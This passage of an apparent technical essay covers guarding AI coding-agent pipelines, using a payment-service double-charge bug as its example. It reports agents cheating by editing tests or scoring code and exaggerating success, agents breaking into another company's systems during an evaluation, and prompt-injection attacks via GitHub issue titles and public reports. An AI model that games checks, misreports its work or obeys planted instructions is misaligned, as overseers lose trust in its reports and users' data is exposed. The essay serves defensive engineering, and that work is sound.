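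The AI Corner recommends giving reviewers inputs that don't overlap, so that they can't all accept the same false premise. Experiments offer limited guidance on which inputs to choose. Song found that hiding the original request raised the two Gemini reviewers' scores by two or three points and left GPT-5.4's about the same. Song did not test whether these changes were larger than chance would produce. Anthropic's reviewer, described earlier, caught more overreach when it couldn't see the agent's messages. For the double-charge fix, the review agent should probably read the customer's original words and the diff, but not the triage agent's summary or the coding agent's explanation.

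### A check of another kind

The AI Corner argues that the errors of compilers, type checkers and test suites have almost no correlation with a language model's errors, because these tools aren't language models. (A type checker confirms that each operation receives the right kind of data.) The essay proposes that every critical path through a pipeline include at least one check that no model performs.

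A separate checker may add less than its independence suggests. A type checker, for example, catches nearly every type error but can't detect that an agent misread the request. Suppose 40 percent of faults are type errors, and a review agent misses 10 percent of those and 40 percent of all other faults. Alone, the reviewer misses 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 40% = 28 percent of faults. Adding a perfect type checker lowers that only to 24 percent, because the reviewer already caught 90 percent of the type errors.

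Executable specifications can catch faults that compilers can't. These are tests that state a requirement as an example, such as "if a customer's app sends the same order twice, the card is charged once". Zietsman's specifications caught all five specialist bugs, including the medical one, but Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were, which no engineer can do in practice. A proof checker can confirm that code meets a stated requirement for every possible input, but it can't confirm that the requirement is right or that no others are missing.

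Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, argues that a check catches more when it examines the work in a different form. Cursor's coding agent, for example, runs the interface it has just written and looks at a screenshot. The idea is plausible, though Meiklejohn offers no measurements comparing this with rereading the code. In the running example, a screenshot of the order history would show one entry where there had been two, and the coding agent would wrongly take that as proof of success. The form of a check matters less than whether it covers what went wrong, which in this case was the customer's money.

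### Agents that agree with each other

This problem extends beyond a single review, as Carlos Perez warns about loops that only confirm one another. In a system of such loops, in a phrase Lema quotes, "everything is consistent and nothing is verified". The system fails as a single loop does, but later and at greater expense.

This could happen at the payment service without any agent behaving unusually. The coding agent mistakenly reports the double charge as fixed, and the triage agent closes the complaint. A reporting agent counts closed complaints and writes that the week went well. Another agent reads the report and relaxes the review rules for payment code. Each agent has used its information correctly, but all of that information depends on the coding agent's claim.

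Perez proposes anchoring the system to measurements its agents can't dispute, rules it can't change, and a definition of "better" that comes from people. For the payment service, the obvious measurement is the card processor's record of money taken. Ordinary code can compare that record with customers' orders and detect two payments for one order, regardless of what the order history shows.

Lema's sales system has several small anchors of this kind. Its log records separately whether the email provider accepted a message and whether the message was delivered, because acceptance doesn't show that it arrived. After an agent invented a date for a report on competitors, Lema added a program that checks whether each cited fact appears word for word in the source material. The program catches invented facts, but it will pass a false statement copied exactly from a source.

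People's judgements can also stop being an independent measurement if the system shapes them. Lema's first design for collecting colleagues' judgements of sales leads included a menu of options, which Lema removed before release after realising that people would pick from it instead of saying what they thought. Colleagues now write a sentence in their own words, then confirm or correct a model's interpretation of it. Similarly, an engineer who can only click "approve" or "reject" cannot report that a fix works but solves the wrong problem.

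### An experiment that would settle it

No experiment so far has separated the effect of using a different reviewer from the effect of using a better one. Song proposes varying the maker, the reviewing model and the context independently, and this design could be adapted for code.

1. Two strong models from different companies, A and B, each fix the same bug reports from private repositories, so that neither has seen the answers in training.
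2. Engineers find the faults in those fixes through long use and careful testing. Nobody plants any.
3. Each model reviews both models' fixes, with and without a record of the session that produced them.
4. The researchers count missed faults and false alarms, and compare pairs of reviews that cost the same.

If B misses fewer faults than A in both models' work, B is the better reviewer and its independence may not matter. If each model misses, for example, 45 percent of the faults in its own work but only 35 percent of those in the other's, the benefit comes from the difference between the models. Telling those two rates apart takes about 370 faults in each group by the usual statistical standards, more than twice as many as Song planted. Adding a group in which the money for the second review is spent on more tests would show whether a second model is the best use of that money.

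A company can run a smaller version of this test on its own past releases. The payment team could collect the faults that reached customers over the past year, restore the code as it was before each release, and run several candidate reviewers on it. These faults all got past the team's existing checks, so the best reviewer to add is the one that catches the most of them without objecting to too many sound changes.

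## Who may change the tests?

A better reviewer helps little if the coding agent can rewrite the tests. In the payment service's table of powers, only one engineer may change them. Suppose the coding agent could too, and its latest attempt to fix the double charge fails a test that sends one order twice and expects one payment. The agent could then finish its task either by repairing the payment code or by changing one line of the test to expect two payments. In both cases the pipeline reports that all tests passed, so the engineer who approves releases can't tell from the report whether the code was fixed.

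An agent can wrongly change a test without intending to deceive. If it has misread the bug report, it may conclude that the test is out of date and change it, removing the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the misreading.

A ban on agents changing tests causes problems when requirements change. If a company starts letting customers pay in two instalments, a test that expects one payment per order has to change along with the code. Some tests are also wrong from the start. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) used 154 problems from LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming-contest problems, and found nine (about 6 percent) whose tests contradicted the problem statement or rejected correct answers. An ordinary company's tests are unlikely to be much better, since people write them in a hurry and seldom reread them.

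### How often agents cheat

Rates of reward hacking vary widely between models. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how AI agents behave. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

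Cheating rates also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11 percent of the time on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That was the lowest rate in the comparison, and the next lowest was 39 percent. A team can use such figures to rank models, but not to predict how often an agent will cheat in its own pipeline.

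Even the lowest cheating rates matter because agents have many chances to cheat each day, as Gray Swan argues in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Suppose the payment service's agents open 50 pull requests a day, ten of which offer a tempting shortcut. If they take the shortcut 0.8 percent of the time, the team gets one dishonest change about every 12 working days. At 4.1 percent it gets about two a week, and at 62.8 percent about six a day.

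Rogero (2026) reviewed the evidence up to September in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. Rogero finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but studies disagree about whether they cheat more often. Agents that find one route closed often look for another, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents went as far as breaking into another company's systems during an evaluation. Cheating also happens in ordinary work. The research group Transluce searched records of real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on them, and found a flagrant or highly consequential case in nearly 2 percent of the sessions.

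### Tests that nobody can honestly pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) examines what agents do when a test is wrong. The researchers had a model alter the tests for 103 contest problems and 349 repairs to real open-source software so that they contradicted the written specification. Each task has one version in which a single test expects a wrong answer and another in which two tests expect different answers to the same question. Agents were told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any agent that passed had therefore broken the specification or changed the tests.

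GPT-5, one of the strongest models at the time, passed 76 percent of the software repairs with one wrong test and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9 percent of the contest problems with one wrong test. The contest problems each fit in a single file, whereas the repairs involved large projects and gave the agent more tools. Either difference could explain the gap.

Gabor and colleagues object that in many of these "cheats" the agent corrected a test that was wrong, which is arguably what a good programmer would do. This is a reasonable defence of the agent's motives, but the agent had an instruction to stop. If it quietly corrects the test, nobody else finds out that the test and the specification disagreed, and in another case the specification may be the one that is wrong.

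These models are more than a year old, and the tracker suggests that the best current models cheat far less. The comparisons between protections will probably apply to newer models better than the rates do.

### An instruction

An instruction in the prompt is the weakest protection for tests. Zhong and colleagues compared two such instructions. The loose one told agents to implement the specification and not to modify the tests. The strict one also told them to stop and report a flawed test. The table shows how often agents passed tasks with contradictory tests.

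| Model and task | Looser instruction | Stricter instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, contest problems | over 85% | 1% |
| o3, contest problems | over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5, software repairs | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, software repairs | 55% | 50% |

The same change of wording nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on small problems but made only a modest difference on large ones. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found even less effect in a 2025 experiment that Rogero reproduces. A model cheated in 80 percent of its runs both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. When asked to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended, it cheated in 95 percent. A clear instruction takes almost no effort to add and belongs in every prompt, but a team can't know in advance whether it will work.

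### Read-only files

Making tests read-only lets an agent see them but not change them. Zhong and colleagues got the same effect by restoring the original tests before scoring. With this protection, agents succeeded at honest tasks about as often as they did with full access. It worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1. On the repairs with contradictory tests, Claude models did more than 79 percent of their cheating by editing tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, most of which don't involve editing tests, so the protection stopped less of their cheating.

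In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, an agent repeatedly changes the code that trains a small language model and keeps a change if the model's score improves. The agent may not edit the file that computes the score, so that every experiment is measured the same way and the agent can't raise its score by redefining it. If the agent has write access to that file, the rule is only an instruction, and the operator should make the file read-only for the agent.

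### A trusted copy, run elsewhere

Even when the test files are read-only, the tests still run on a machine where the agent has been working. A stronger protection is to run them in a separate environment, from a copy the agent has never been able to change.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested agents that tried to improve three machine-learning programs, which predicted credit risk, recognised images and classified the mood of sentences. When agents could edit the scoring code, they tampered with it in half of the runs. When a trusted outside copy of the code computed the score, no tampering succeeded. This protection made a typical run 25 to 31 percent longer.

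The drop in successful tampering to zero is more informative than the starting rate of 50 percent. Atinafu and Cohen tested only two small open models and counted any change to the scoring program as an attempt. Each model also ran in two agent designs, so a rate of exactly half may mean that tampering occurred in every run of one design and in none of the other.

They also ran scripted attacks, which changed the scoring code and read the held-out answers. Protecting the scoring code and blocking access to the answers stopped every attack only when used together, because either one alone left the other target open.

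*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested a similar bundle of protections on 13 stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The unprotected version stored the scoring files beside the agent's work, as is common practice. The protected version blocked changes to those files, reduced agents' access to other files, verified each step and rejected malformed results. The whole bundle cut cheating by 87.7 percent, from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, while the most effective single measure cut it by 41.5 percent. With the whole bundle, the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent.

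This is the best evidence that a team can protect its tests without making its agents less useful. But two Claude models that never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks cheated in 1.2 and 1.8 percent of runs on harder versions. Those increases could be chance, though none of the 13 models cheated less on the harder tasks.

At the payment service, the test run should start on a fresh machine and fetch its tests from the main branch, not from the coding agent's branch. The agent can run its own copy of the tests while it works, but only the results from the main branch's tests count. Everything else that affects the verdict, such as the expected results and the settings that choose which tests run, also has to come from the main branch. If a pull request adds tests, the pipeline can run those as well, but they shouldn't replace the ones from the main branch.

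### Hidden tests

An agent that cannot change the tests can still write code that works for those particular tests and little else. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests completely, cheating on the impossible tasks fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the solvable ones. Tests contain details that a written task often omits, such as the exact wording of an error message, and agents use test failures to find their own mistakes. Most teams will therefore want to show an agent some tests and hide others.

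Two studies of held-out tests appear to disagree about whether this is worth doing.

Gabor and colleagues held back a random 30 percent of the tests for each contest problem, up to ten tests, and gave the rest to the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. They treated programs as suspect if they passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and found fourteen. Seven were cheats and three were shortcuts that worked on most inputs, but the other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every test, visible and hidden.

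A model judge, GPT-5, did better. It read the problem and the finished program and, on the problems with sound tests, raised one false alarm and missed no known cheat. This record is less impressive than it looks, because people only spot-checked the programs that no method had flagged, and the study had only 12 cases of cheating. Still, Gabor and colleagues reasonably concluded that adding held-out tests to the judge helped very little.

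Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, reached a much more favourable view of hidden tests. They had agents build 30 programs from scratch, from a reader for a simple data format to the core of an operating system. The visible tests check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine features in the way a user would, without adding any requirement that the specification lacks. For a finished program c, the gap is

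Δ(c) = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed)

A program that meets the specification should have a gap of zero. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, yet the gap persisted. Its 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Size predicts the gap only roughly, since some small programs did badly and some large ones did well.

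### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ mainly in which tests the researchers hid. Gabor and colleagues hid a random sample of the existing tests, which missed the same problems as the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues hid tests of a different kind.

If a faulty program fails on 5 percent of the kind of case that the tests cover, it has about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing ten hidden tests of that kind. Using more hidden tests lowers that chance. But if the fault appears only in a kind of case that nobody tests, the program will pass no matter how many hidden tests there are.

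The fix that hid duplicate entries is a fault of that kind. The payment service's original tests checked only the order history, so holding back a random third of them would not have caught it. The fix would have failed a hidden test in the style of SpecBench, which would simulate a purchase where the connection drops and the app resends the order, then check how much money the card processor took.

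Program size matters too. A contest solution is short enough for a judge to read in full and has few features to combine. When Zhong and colleagues had models look for cheating, the models caught 86 to 89 percent of it on contest problems but only 42 to 65 percent on repairs to large projects. Model judges are therefore weakest on the large programs where SpecBench found its widest gaps, so hidden tests are worth using there even if a judge already reads every change.

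The studies also measured different things. Gabor and colleagues tested whether an agent had cheated, while SpecBench measures whether the program works. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking. That label is too broad, because they read the programs and found that deliberate cheating was rare. Most failures came from features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all of its visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones because its parts didn't share information. A release gate has to stop such a program whether or not the agent meant to cheat.

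Hidden tests can also catch a shortcut that breaks no rule. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants a misleading pattern in the public test data for machine-learning tasks and removes it from a hidden portion. An agent that relies on the pattern gets a high public score and a lower hidden one. It has changed no file and read nothing forbidden, so protecting the scoring code would not have prevented the shortcut.

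### Keeping hidden tests useful

StrongDM's user scenarios resemble SpecBench's hidden tests because both imitate real use of the product. Storing the scenarios outside the codebase hides them only if the coding agents can't access that location.

Writing more tests and showing them to the agent is no substitute. When Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task, grew by 25 points on a compiler task, and hardly changed on several others.

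Hidden tests also become less useful over time. If the pipeline tells the coding agent which hidden test failed and what the expected output was, that test is no longer hidden. The pipeline can instead name the requirement that the change violated, such as that an order must never be charged twice, without revealing the test's inputs. Somebody should also write new hidden tests from time to time, preferably based on faults that reached customers.

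Hidden tests may make agents more likely to cheat. In Thaman's longer tasks, cheating rose sharply at the fifth step, the first that the scoring program checked against criteria the agent couldn't see. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive when an agent can't confirm that its work is right. If so, hidden tests need the protection of a separate environment more than visible ones do.

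### A separate owner

These protections restrict the agent while it works on a change, but they don't specify who may change a test when it needs changing. Usually, that is an owner who doesn't write the code under test. On GitHub, the payment team can enforce this by naming the test owners in its CODEOWNERS file and requiring their approval for any edit to the test folder or the settings that control the test run.

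None of these studies measured separate ownership. The reasons for it are the older argument for separation of duties and the fact that the other protections lose their value if the maker can have them removed. Another agent could own the tests, but two agents may misread a specification in the same way, so a person should own the tests that protect customers' money.

The rule applies to any optimiser, meaning any process that adjusts something to raise a score. For example, Lema's Analyst agent may adjust the weights of its search channels within limits, because these are parameters for it to tune. It may only propose changes to company policy, which a person has to make, because the policy is part of the definition of success.

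Lema also had to decide which evidence could justify an adjustment. A channel can produce many promising leads who never buy anything, so people's verdicts on the leads override the count. Some weights predict whether a company would make a good customer, and so help determine which leads count as promising. Judging those weights by the number of promising leads would be circular, so the Analyst can use only people's verdicts for them. The system is designed to record the evidence for each adjustment and the scores at the time, then wait two full weekly cycles before judging the result.

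Even Lema's colleagues can't overwrite a score, because a hand-edited score would stay fixed whatever later evidence showed. They can instead record a verdict on a lead, and the scoring code takes that verdict into account.

Keeping the evaluation file fixed prevents an agent from tampering with the tests, but doesn't make the tests complete. SpecBench describes a search program that kept whichever version of a compiler passed the most visible tests. It found a genuine compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones, but chose a version that passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, although nobody had edited a test. Autoresearch also keeps the version with the best visible score. When Zhao and colleagues tried that method with Codex, it produced a wider gap between visible and hidden scores than the other two search methods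 did. With another agent, OpenCode, its gap was smaller than that of one of the other methods.

Lema's distinction suggests letting agents make tests stricter but not looser. The coding agent may propose new tests at any time, since an extra test can't make it easier for its change to pass. Removing or relaxing a test requires the owner's approval.

New tests still need the owner's approval before they can block anyone else's work. The agent that hid duplicate entries might well have added a test requiring two identical orders to appear as one. That test would later block a correct change for customers who really had bought the same thing twice.

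### When the agent disputes a test

Suppose the coding agent correctly fixes the double charge. The new code checks whether the service has already charged for an order number and, if so, returns the original receipt. An old test now fails because it sends the same order twice and checks for two different receipts. Its author assumed that every request was a new purchase, but the specification requires the service to charge once per order, however often the app sends it.

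1. The coding agent files a claim and stops working on the fix. The claim identifies the exact version of the test, the requirement it contradicts and the result the agent considers correct. The agent can't edit the test or turn it off.
2. Ordinary code runs the test several times on both the main branch and the fix. If the results vary from run to run, the test is unreliable or the machine is faulty, and the dispute is about something else.
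3. The engineer who owns the tests compares the test with the specification before looking at the fix. Seeing a finished repair that needs only this one test out of the way could make the claim more persuasive than it should be. A review agent can offer a first opinion, but the engineer decides.
4. The engineer agrees that the test is wrong and corrects it in a pull request that contains nothing else. The corrected test expects the original receipt and a single payment. A second person approves it.
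5. The current code fails the corrected test, so the rule that the main branch must always pass would keep the correction out. The engineer therefore marks the test as a known failure, which lets the pipeline record the result without blocking other work.
6. The coding agent updates its fix, and the pipeline runs it against the trusted copy of the corrected test. This fix has to pass despite the mark. Once the fix has merged, the engineer removes the mark, and the test applies to every later change.

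If the engineer had rejected the claim, the agent would have received the reason, and the pipeline would have refused another claim about the same version of the test unless it included new evidence. If the specification hadn't settled the question, the claim would have gone to whoever decides what the service should do, because otherwise an engineer could accidentally set company policy while editing a test.

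Changing the test and the code separately gives the team four results to compare.

| | Old test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | passes | fails |
| Repaired code | fails | passes |

If one pull request had changed both the code and the test, the pipeline would have run only the repaired code against the corrected test. The old code's failure on the corrected test is just as important, because it shows that the test can detect a double charge. A pass would probably have meant that the engineer had weakened the test by mistake. But if the original test was merely too strict, for instance about the wording of a receipt, the old code may also be correct, in which case it should pass.

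There is some evidence that giving agents a way to object reduces cheating. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a person. On repairs with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, with a fairly small drop in their success on honest tasks. Flagging helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less, so a team should keep the tests locked even if it lets agents dispute them.

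### The cost of a wrong test

Critics of locked tests point out that an incorrect test blocks good work. Customers keep paying twice while the claim about the receipts waits for the engineer's review. If the engineer is on holiday and nobody else may change the test, the lock does more damage than most cheating would.

A wrong test can also cause the cheating that the lock is meant to prevent, because an agent that can neither pass the test honestly nor report it can finish only by cheating. Gabor and colleagues caught Codex cheating once on the 145 problems with sound tests and four times on the nine with flawed tests. They caught Claude Code three times in each group. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference is very large.

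The objection is strong against a lock with no appeal. Suppose the payment service's agents dispute ten tests a week and are right about two of them. If nobody reviews the disputes, two good fixes get stuck every week. If the agents may edit the tests, they weaken eight sound tests a week, or about 400 a year, and each can let faults through for as long as it stays in use. An engineer who spends 20 minutes on each dispute can rule on all ten in a little over three hours.

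Those three hours are useful only if they come soon enough. A claim that blocks an urgent fix should therefore go to a deputy if the owner doesn't respond within a set time. If customers are losing money in the meantime, the engineer on duty can approve the fix for release despite the disputed test, but the approval covers only that version of the fix and that one test. The test still blocks every other change until its owner rules on the claim.

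If the record of claims shows that the owner keeps upholding claims about one part of the service, the tests for that part need rewriting. If it shows that the owner rejects nearly all of an agent's claims, the agent probably lacks some document that the engineers take for granted, and supplying it may prevent the next dispute.

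## Which events may start work or trigger another subgraph?

Anyone who can trigger work can indirectly use the authority of whatever it starts, so the "Trigger other work" column in the payment service's table of powers grants more than it appears to. A coding agent that disputes a test can't change anything itself, but its claim starts several test runs and takes twenty minutes of an engineer's time. A customer's bug report can have a larger effect, because it starts the triage agent, the coding agent and the test run, possibly before any employee has read it.

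### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a failure at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

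Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy. It had authority from both Tymshare and the user, but no way to specify which to use for a particular file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became dangerous only when Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and also grants the right to write to it. To direct the debugging output to the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for that file, which the user didn't have.

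The triage agent is a deputy of the same kind, because it can start the company's coding agent and it takes its input from strangers. Before an event starts anything, the pipeline must check whether the event is authentic, whether its sender may start this particular work, and whether the agent may follow instructions in the event's text. Engineers have had good methods for proving authenticity for years, and careful settings can handle most of the second check, but nobody has a complete solution for hostile text.

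### Proving where an event came from

Many events reach a pipeline as webhooks, messages that one service sends to another's web address when something happens. Anyone who learns the address can send a message there, so the receiver needs proof of origin. The usual proof is a signature made with a shared secret:

1. The payment team and its help-desk provider agree on a secret key.
2. When a customer files a report, the help desk computes a short code from the key and the exact contents of the message, and sends the code along with the message.
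3. The pipeline computes the code again from its own copy of the key and the message as it arrived. As with a hash, any change to the message produces a different code.
4. If the two codes differ, the pipeline discards the message and starts nothing. The comparison should take equally long wherever the codes differ, or an attacker could work out the right code by timing the refusals.

A valid signature doesn't stop a replay, in which an attacker copies a genuine message and sends it again. If someone recorded the monitor's alarm on Monday and resent it on Thursday, the signature would still be valid and the pipeline would roll back a healthy release. The monitor should include the time and a unique event number in the part it signs. The pipeline can then reject any message more than, say, five minutes old, and any event number it has already handled. The alarm should also name the version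 it concerns, for the same reason an approval should.

Legitimate senders also send the same message more than once. When a help desk gets no reply, either its message or the reply may have been lost, so it sends the message again. The customer's app did this in the double-charge case. An idempotency key, a number that stays the same on every attempt, lets the receiver do the work once and answer later attempts with the stored result. The repaired payment code uses the order number as its key, and a pipeline can use the event number.

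This takes some care to get right:

- The pipeline should save the key and queue the job in a single database transaction. If it saves the key and then crashes, the next attempt looks like a duplicate and the work never happens. If it queues the job first, a crash can lead to two jobs.
- Each new attempt needs a fresh time and signature but the old event number. Otherwise, the replay check will reject an honest retry that arrives an hour late.
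- The pipeline has to remember event numbers for as long as the sender may keep trying, which can be days.
- If a known key arrives with different contents, the pipeline should report an error, because the message isn't a duplicate.

A valid signature proves only that someone who holds the key sent this exact text. The help desk signs every report its customers type, so a signed report can still contain hostile text.

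### Who may start a run

On GitHub, anyone with write access to a repository can by default start its automated jobs, called workflows. GitHub also used to run the version of the workflow file in the commit that triggered it, so an attacker with write access could rewrite the file and have GitHub execute it. In June, GitHub (2026) introduced central rules that it checks before a run begins, first in preview and now in general availability. Administrators can list which people, roles, apps and kinds of event may start workflows. A team can therefore let an agent contribute code without letting it run the pipeline.

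An older rule deals with endless chains. Suppose a workflow tidies the code's formatting whenever someone pushes a change, then pushes the tidied version. That push is also an event, so the workflow could keep starting itself. GitHub gives workflows a built-in token for acting on their own repository, and events created with that token generally start no new workflow. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* lists the exceptions:

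- An explicit request to start a workflow, which GitHub calls a dispatch, always creates a run.
- Opening, updating or reopening a pull request creates a run, but the run waits until a person with write access approves it.

Before the pull request exception took effect in June 2026, no tests ran on pull requests opened by GitHub's automation account, and teams could merge them untested by accident, according to GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026). The rule against endless chains had stopped those tests from running.

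The protection also depends on which token a workflow uses. To let one workflow start another, a team can use a personal access token or an app's token instead, as GitHub suggests. Events created with that token start workflows as usual, and pull request runs no longer wait for approval. An engineer who swaps tokens to get a job to start may not realise that this removes both the loop protection and the human check.

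If the payment service's agents open 50 pull requests a day, somebody has to click the approval button 50 times, and the studies of permission requests suggest that this person will soon stop reading what they approve. Most teams would do better to run unreviewed code on a machine without secrets or write permissions, where a careless approval can do little harm.

GitHub has a stricter check for workflow runs it identifies as potentially malicious. Since 28 July 2026, it has held such runs in public repositories, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026). A collaborator must release them through a logged-in web session, which an agent with only an access token presumably can't do.

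A trigger that fails to fire can matter as much as one that fires wrongly. Teams often set a workflow to run only when files in certain folders change. GitHub checks only the first 3,000 files in its list of changes, so the workflow doesn't start if the relevant files come later in the list. An agent that renames a function across a very large codebase could therefore alter payment code without starting the payment tests. GitHub leaves the tests pending and blocks the merge if the team has made them a requirement, but otherwise the change can merge without them.

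### A genuine report with hostile text

Cline, which makes a coding agent of the same name, used an AI agent to sort reports filed in its public repository. Khan (2026) found in *Clinejection* that from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could use that agent to take over Cline's releases.

The workflow put each report's title into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands, so an attacker could get it to run their code by writing instructions in a title. Willison points out that the sorting job had no access to the most important secrets, such as those for publishing releases. But it shared a cache, which stores files to speed up later runs, with the jobs that published Cline's nightly versions. An attacker could tamper with the cache to get code into those jobs and steal their credentials, which were as powerful as the ones for ordinary releases.

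Khan published the finding on 9 February after emails to Cline went unanswered. According to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Cline's maintainers merged a fix about half an hour later and deleted the vulnerable workflows the same day. But on 17 February, someone used a compromised token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. For eight hours, it installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on developers' machines without their consent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Cline then revoked the token and released a clean version, according to Plushcap's *Post-mortem*, which summarises the company's account. The harm was far smaller than the access would have allowed, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program.

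Every report in this attack could have passed an authenticity check, because a real account had filed it through the proper form and Cline had chosen to let anyone's report start the agent. Cline needed to delete the workflow and replace the compromised credentials together. Deleting the workflow closed the way in, but a token that was already compromised still worked eight days later. After an incident like this, a team has to replace every credential that the agent's actions could have reached, including those the agent never held.

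Honest bug reports are full of instructions ("send the same order twice and watch the total"), so filtering out all instructions would remove useful ones too. Models have become good at ignoring hostile instructions. In the outside tests of planted instructions described earlier, 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against Claude models that had no reviewer. On a public form, though, an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.09 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.9991¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 59 percent.

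### An agent that can only ask

GitHub designed its Agentic Workflows, which run agents inside ordinary workflows, on the assumption that the agent will misbehave. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the protections. If the payment service's triage agent ran this way, a report would go through these steps:

1. The report starts a run. The agent works in an isolated container with read-only access to the repository, and a firewall limits which websites it can reach.
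2. The agent holds no secrets. When it calls its model, a separate program adds the credential, and another program holds the credentials for its tools.
3. The agent can't post a comment or open a pull request. It can only record a request to do so.
4. After the agent has stopped, ordinary code removes any request that isn't on the workflow's list, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and strips secrets and unwanted links from the text.
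5. A separate job, which has write permission, carries out the remaining requests.

GitHub designed the delay until the agent has finished so that even a fully compromised agent can't modify the repository directly. Workflows that start from a pull request also ignore forks, which are copies of the repository that outsiders may control, unless the team allows them (GitHub, *Security Best Practices*).

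The agent can make one request depend on another, for example by asking to close a customer's report only if the pull request opens successfully. The pipeline blocks a request if its dependency is missing or circular. But GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that dependencies don't undo requests that have already gone through. If the agent doesn't link the two requests, the pipeline may close the report and then fail to open the pull request with the fix.

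The writing job checks whether the team has allowed that kind of request, but not whether the request is wise. The kinds a team can allow include merging a pull request and approving a waiting workflow run. If a team allows these, an agent with read-only access can do much of what a maintainer can by requesting it. The table of powers should therefore include what an agent can request as well as what it can do directly.

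Read-only access can also leak data. In July 2026 researchers at the security company Noma filed a public report containing hidden instructions. A misconfigured GitHub agent followed them, reading a private repository and posting its contents as a public comment, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo*. The leak required both access to private data and permission to publish. Teams can prevent it by removing either one from any agent that reads text from strangers. In March, GitHub had announced plans for controls based on whether a repository is public and who wrote the text.

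### When one agent starts another

Agents also create events for each other. The triage agent's summary starts the coding agent, whose pull request starts the review agent, and a hostile instruction can travel along the whole chain. One way to contain it is to let each run use only the permissions that both the step and the sender have:

permissions of the run = permissions of the step ∩ permissions of the sender

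This rule would have saved Tymshare's billing file, and L3M applies a similar one when an agent starts a helper. It is too strict for triggers in general, because a useful pipeline has to let senders start work that they don't have permission to do themselves. Under this rule, customers' reports could never lead to a fix because customers can't edit payment code, and the monitor could never start a rollback because it can't deploy anything.

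A pipeline can safely let an event start work if it fixes what the work is and limits what the sender may choose. A monitor can start a rollback but can't pick the version, because the rollback subgraph looks up the last good one itself. Tymshare's compiler let users name the output file, and one user destroyed billing records by giving it the name of the billing file. A customer's report can influence the contents of a draft fix, but not which branch it goes to, which tests it must pass or who approves it.

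*GraphARC*, an open-source program, applies rules of this kind when a model draws up the pipeline at run time. According to *GraphARC*, the model proposes a graph of steps, and ordinary code either admits the whole graph or refuses it with reasons. The check covers several things:

- **Kinds of step.** The plan may use only those on a registered list.
- **Links.** A rule can deny, allow or ask about a link to a particular kind of step. A link that matches no rule is denied.
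- **Cost.** Each kind of step has a worst-case cost. If a search can use 500 tokens and an edit 2,000, a plan with one search and three edits needs 6,500, and the checker refuses it when less than that remains.
- **Shape.** The plan may not contain a cycle or exceed a maximum depth.

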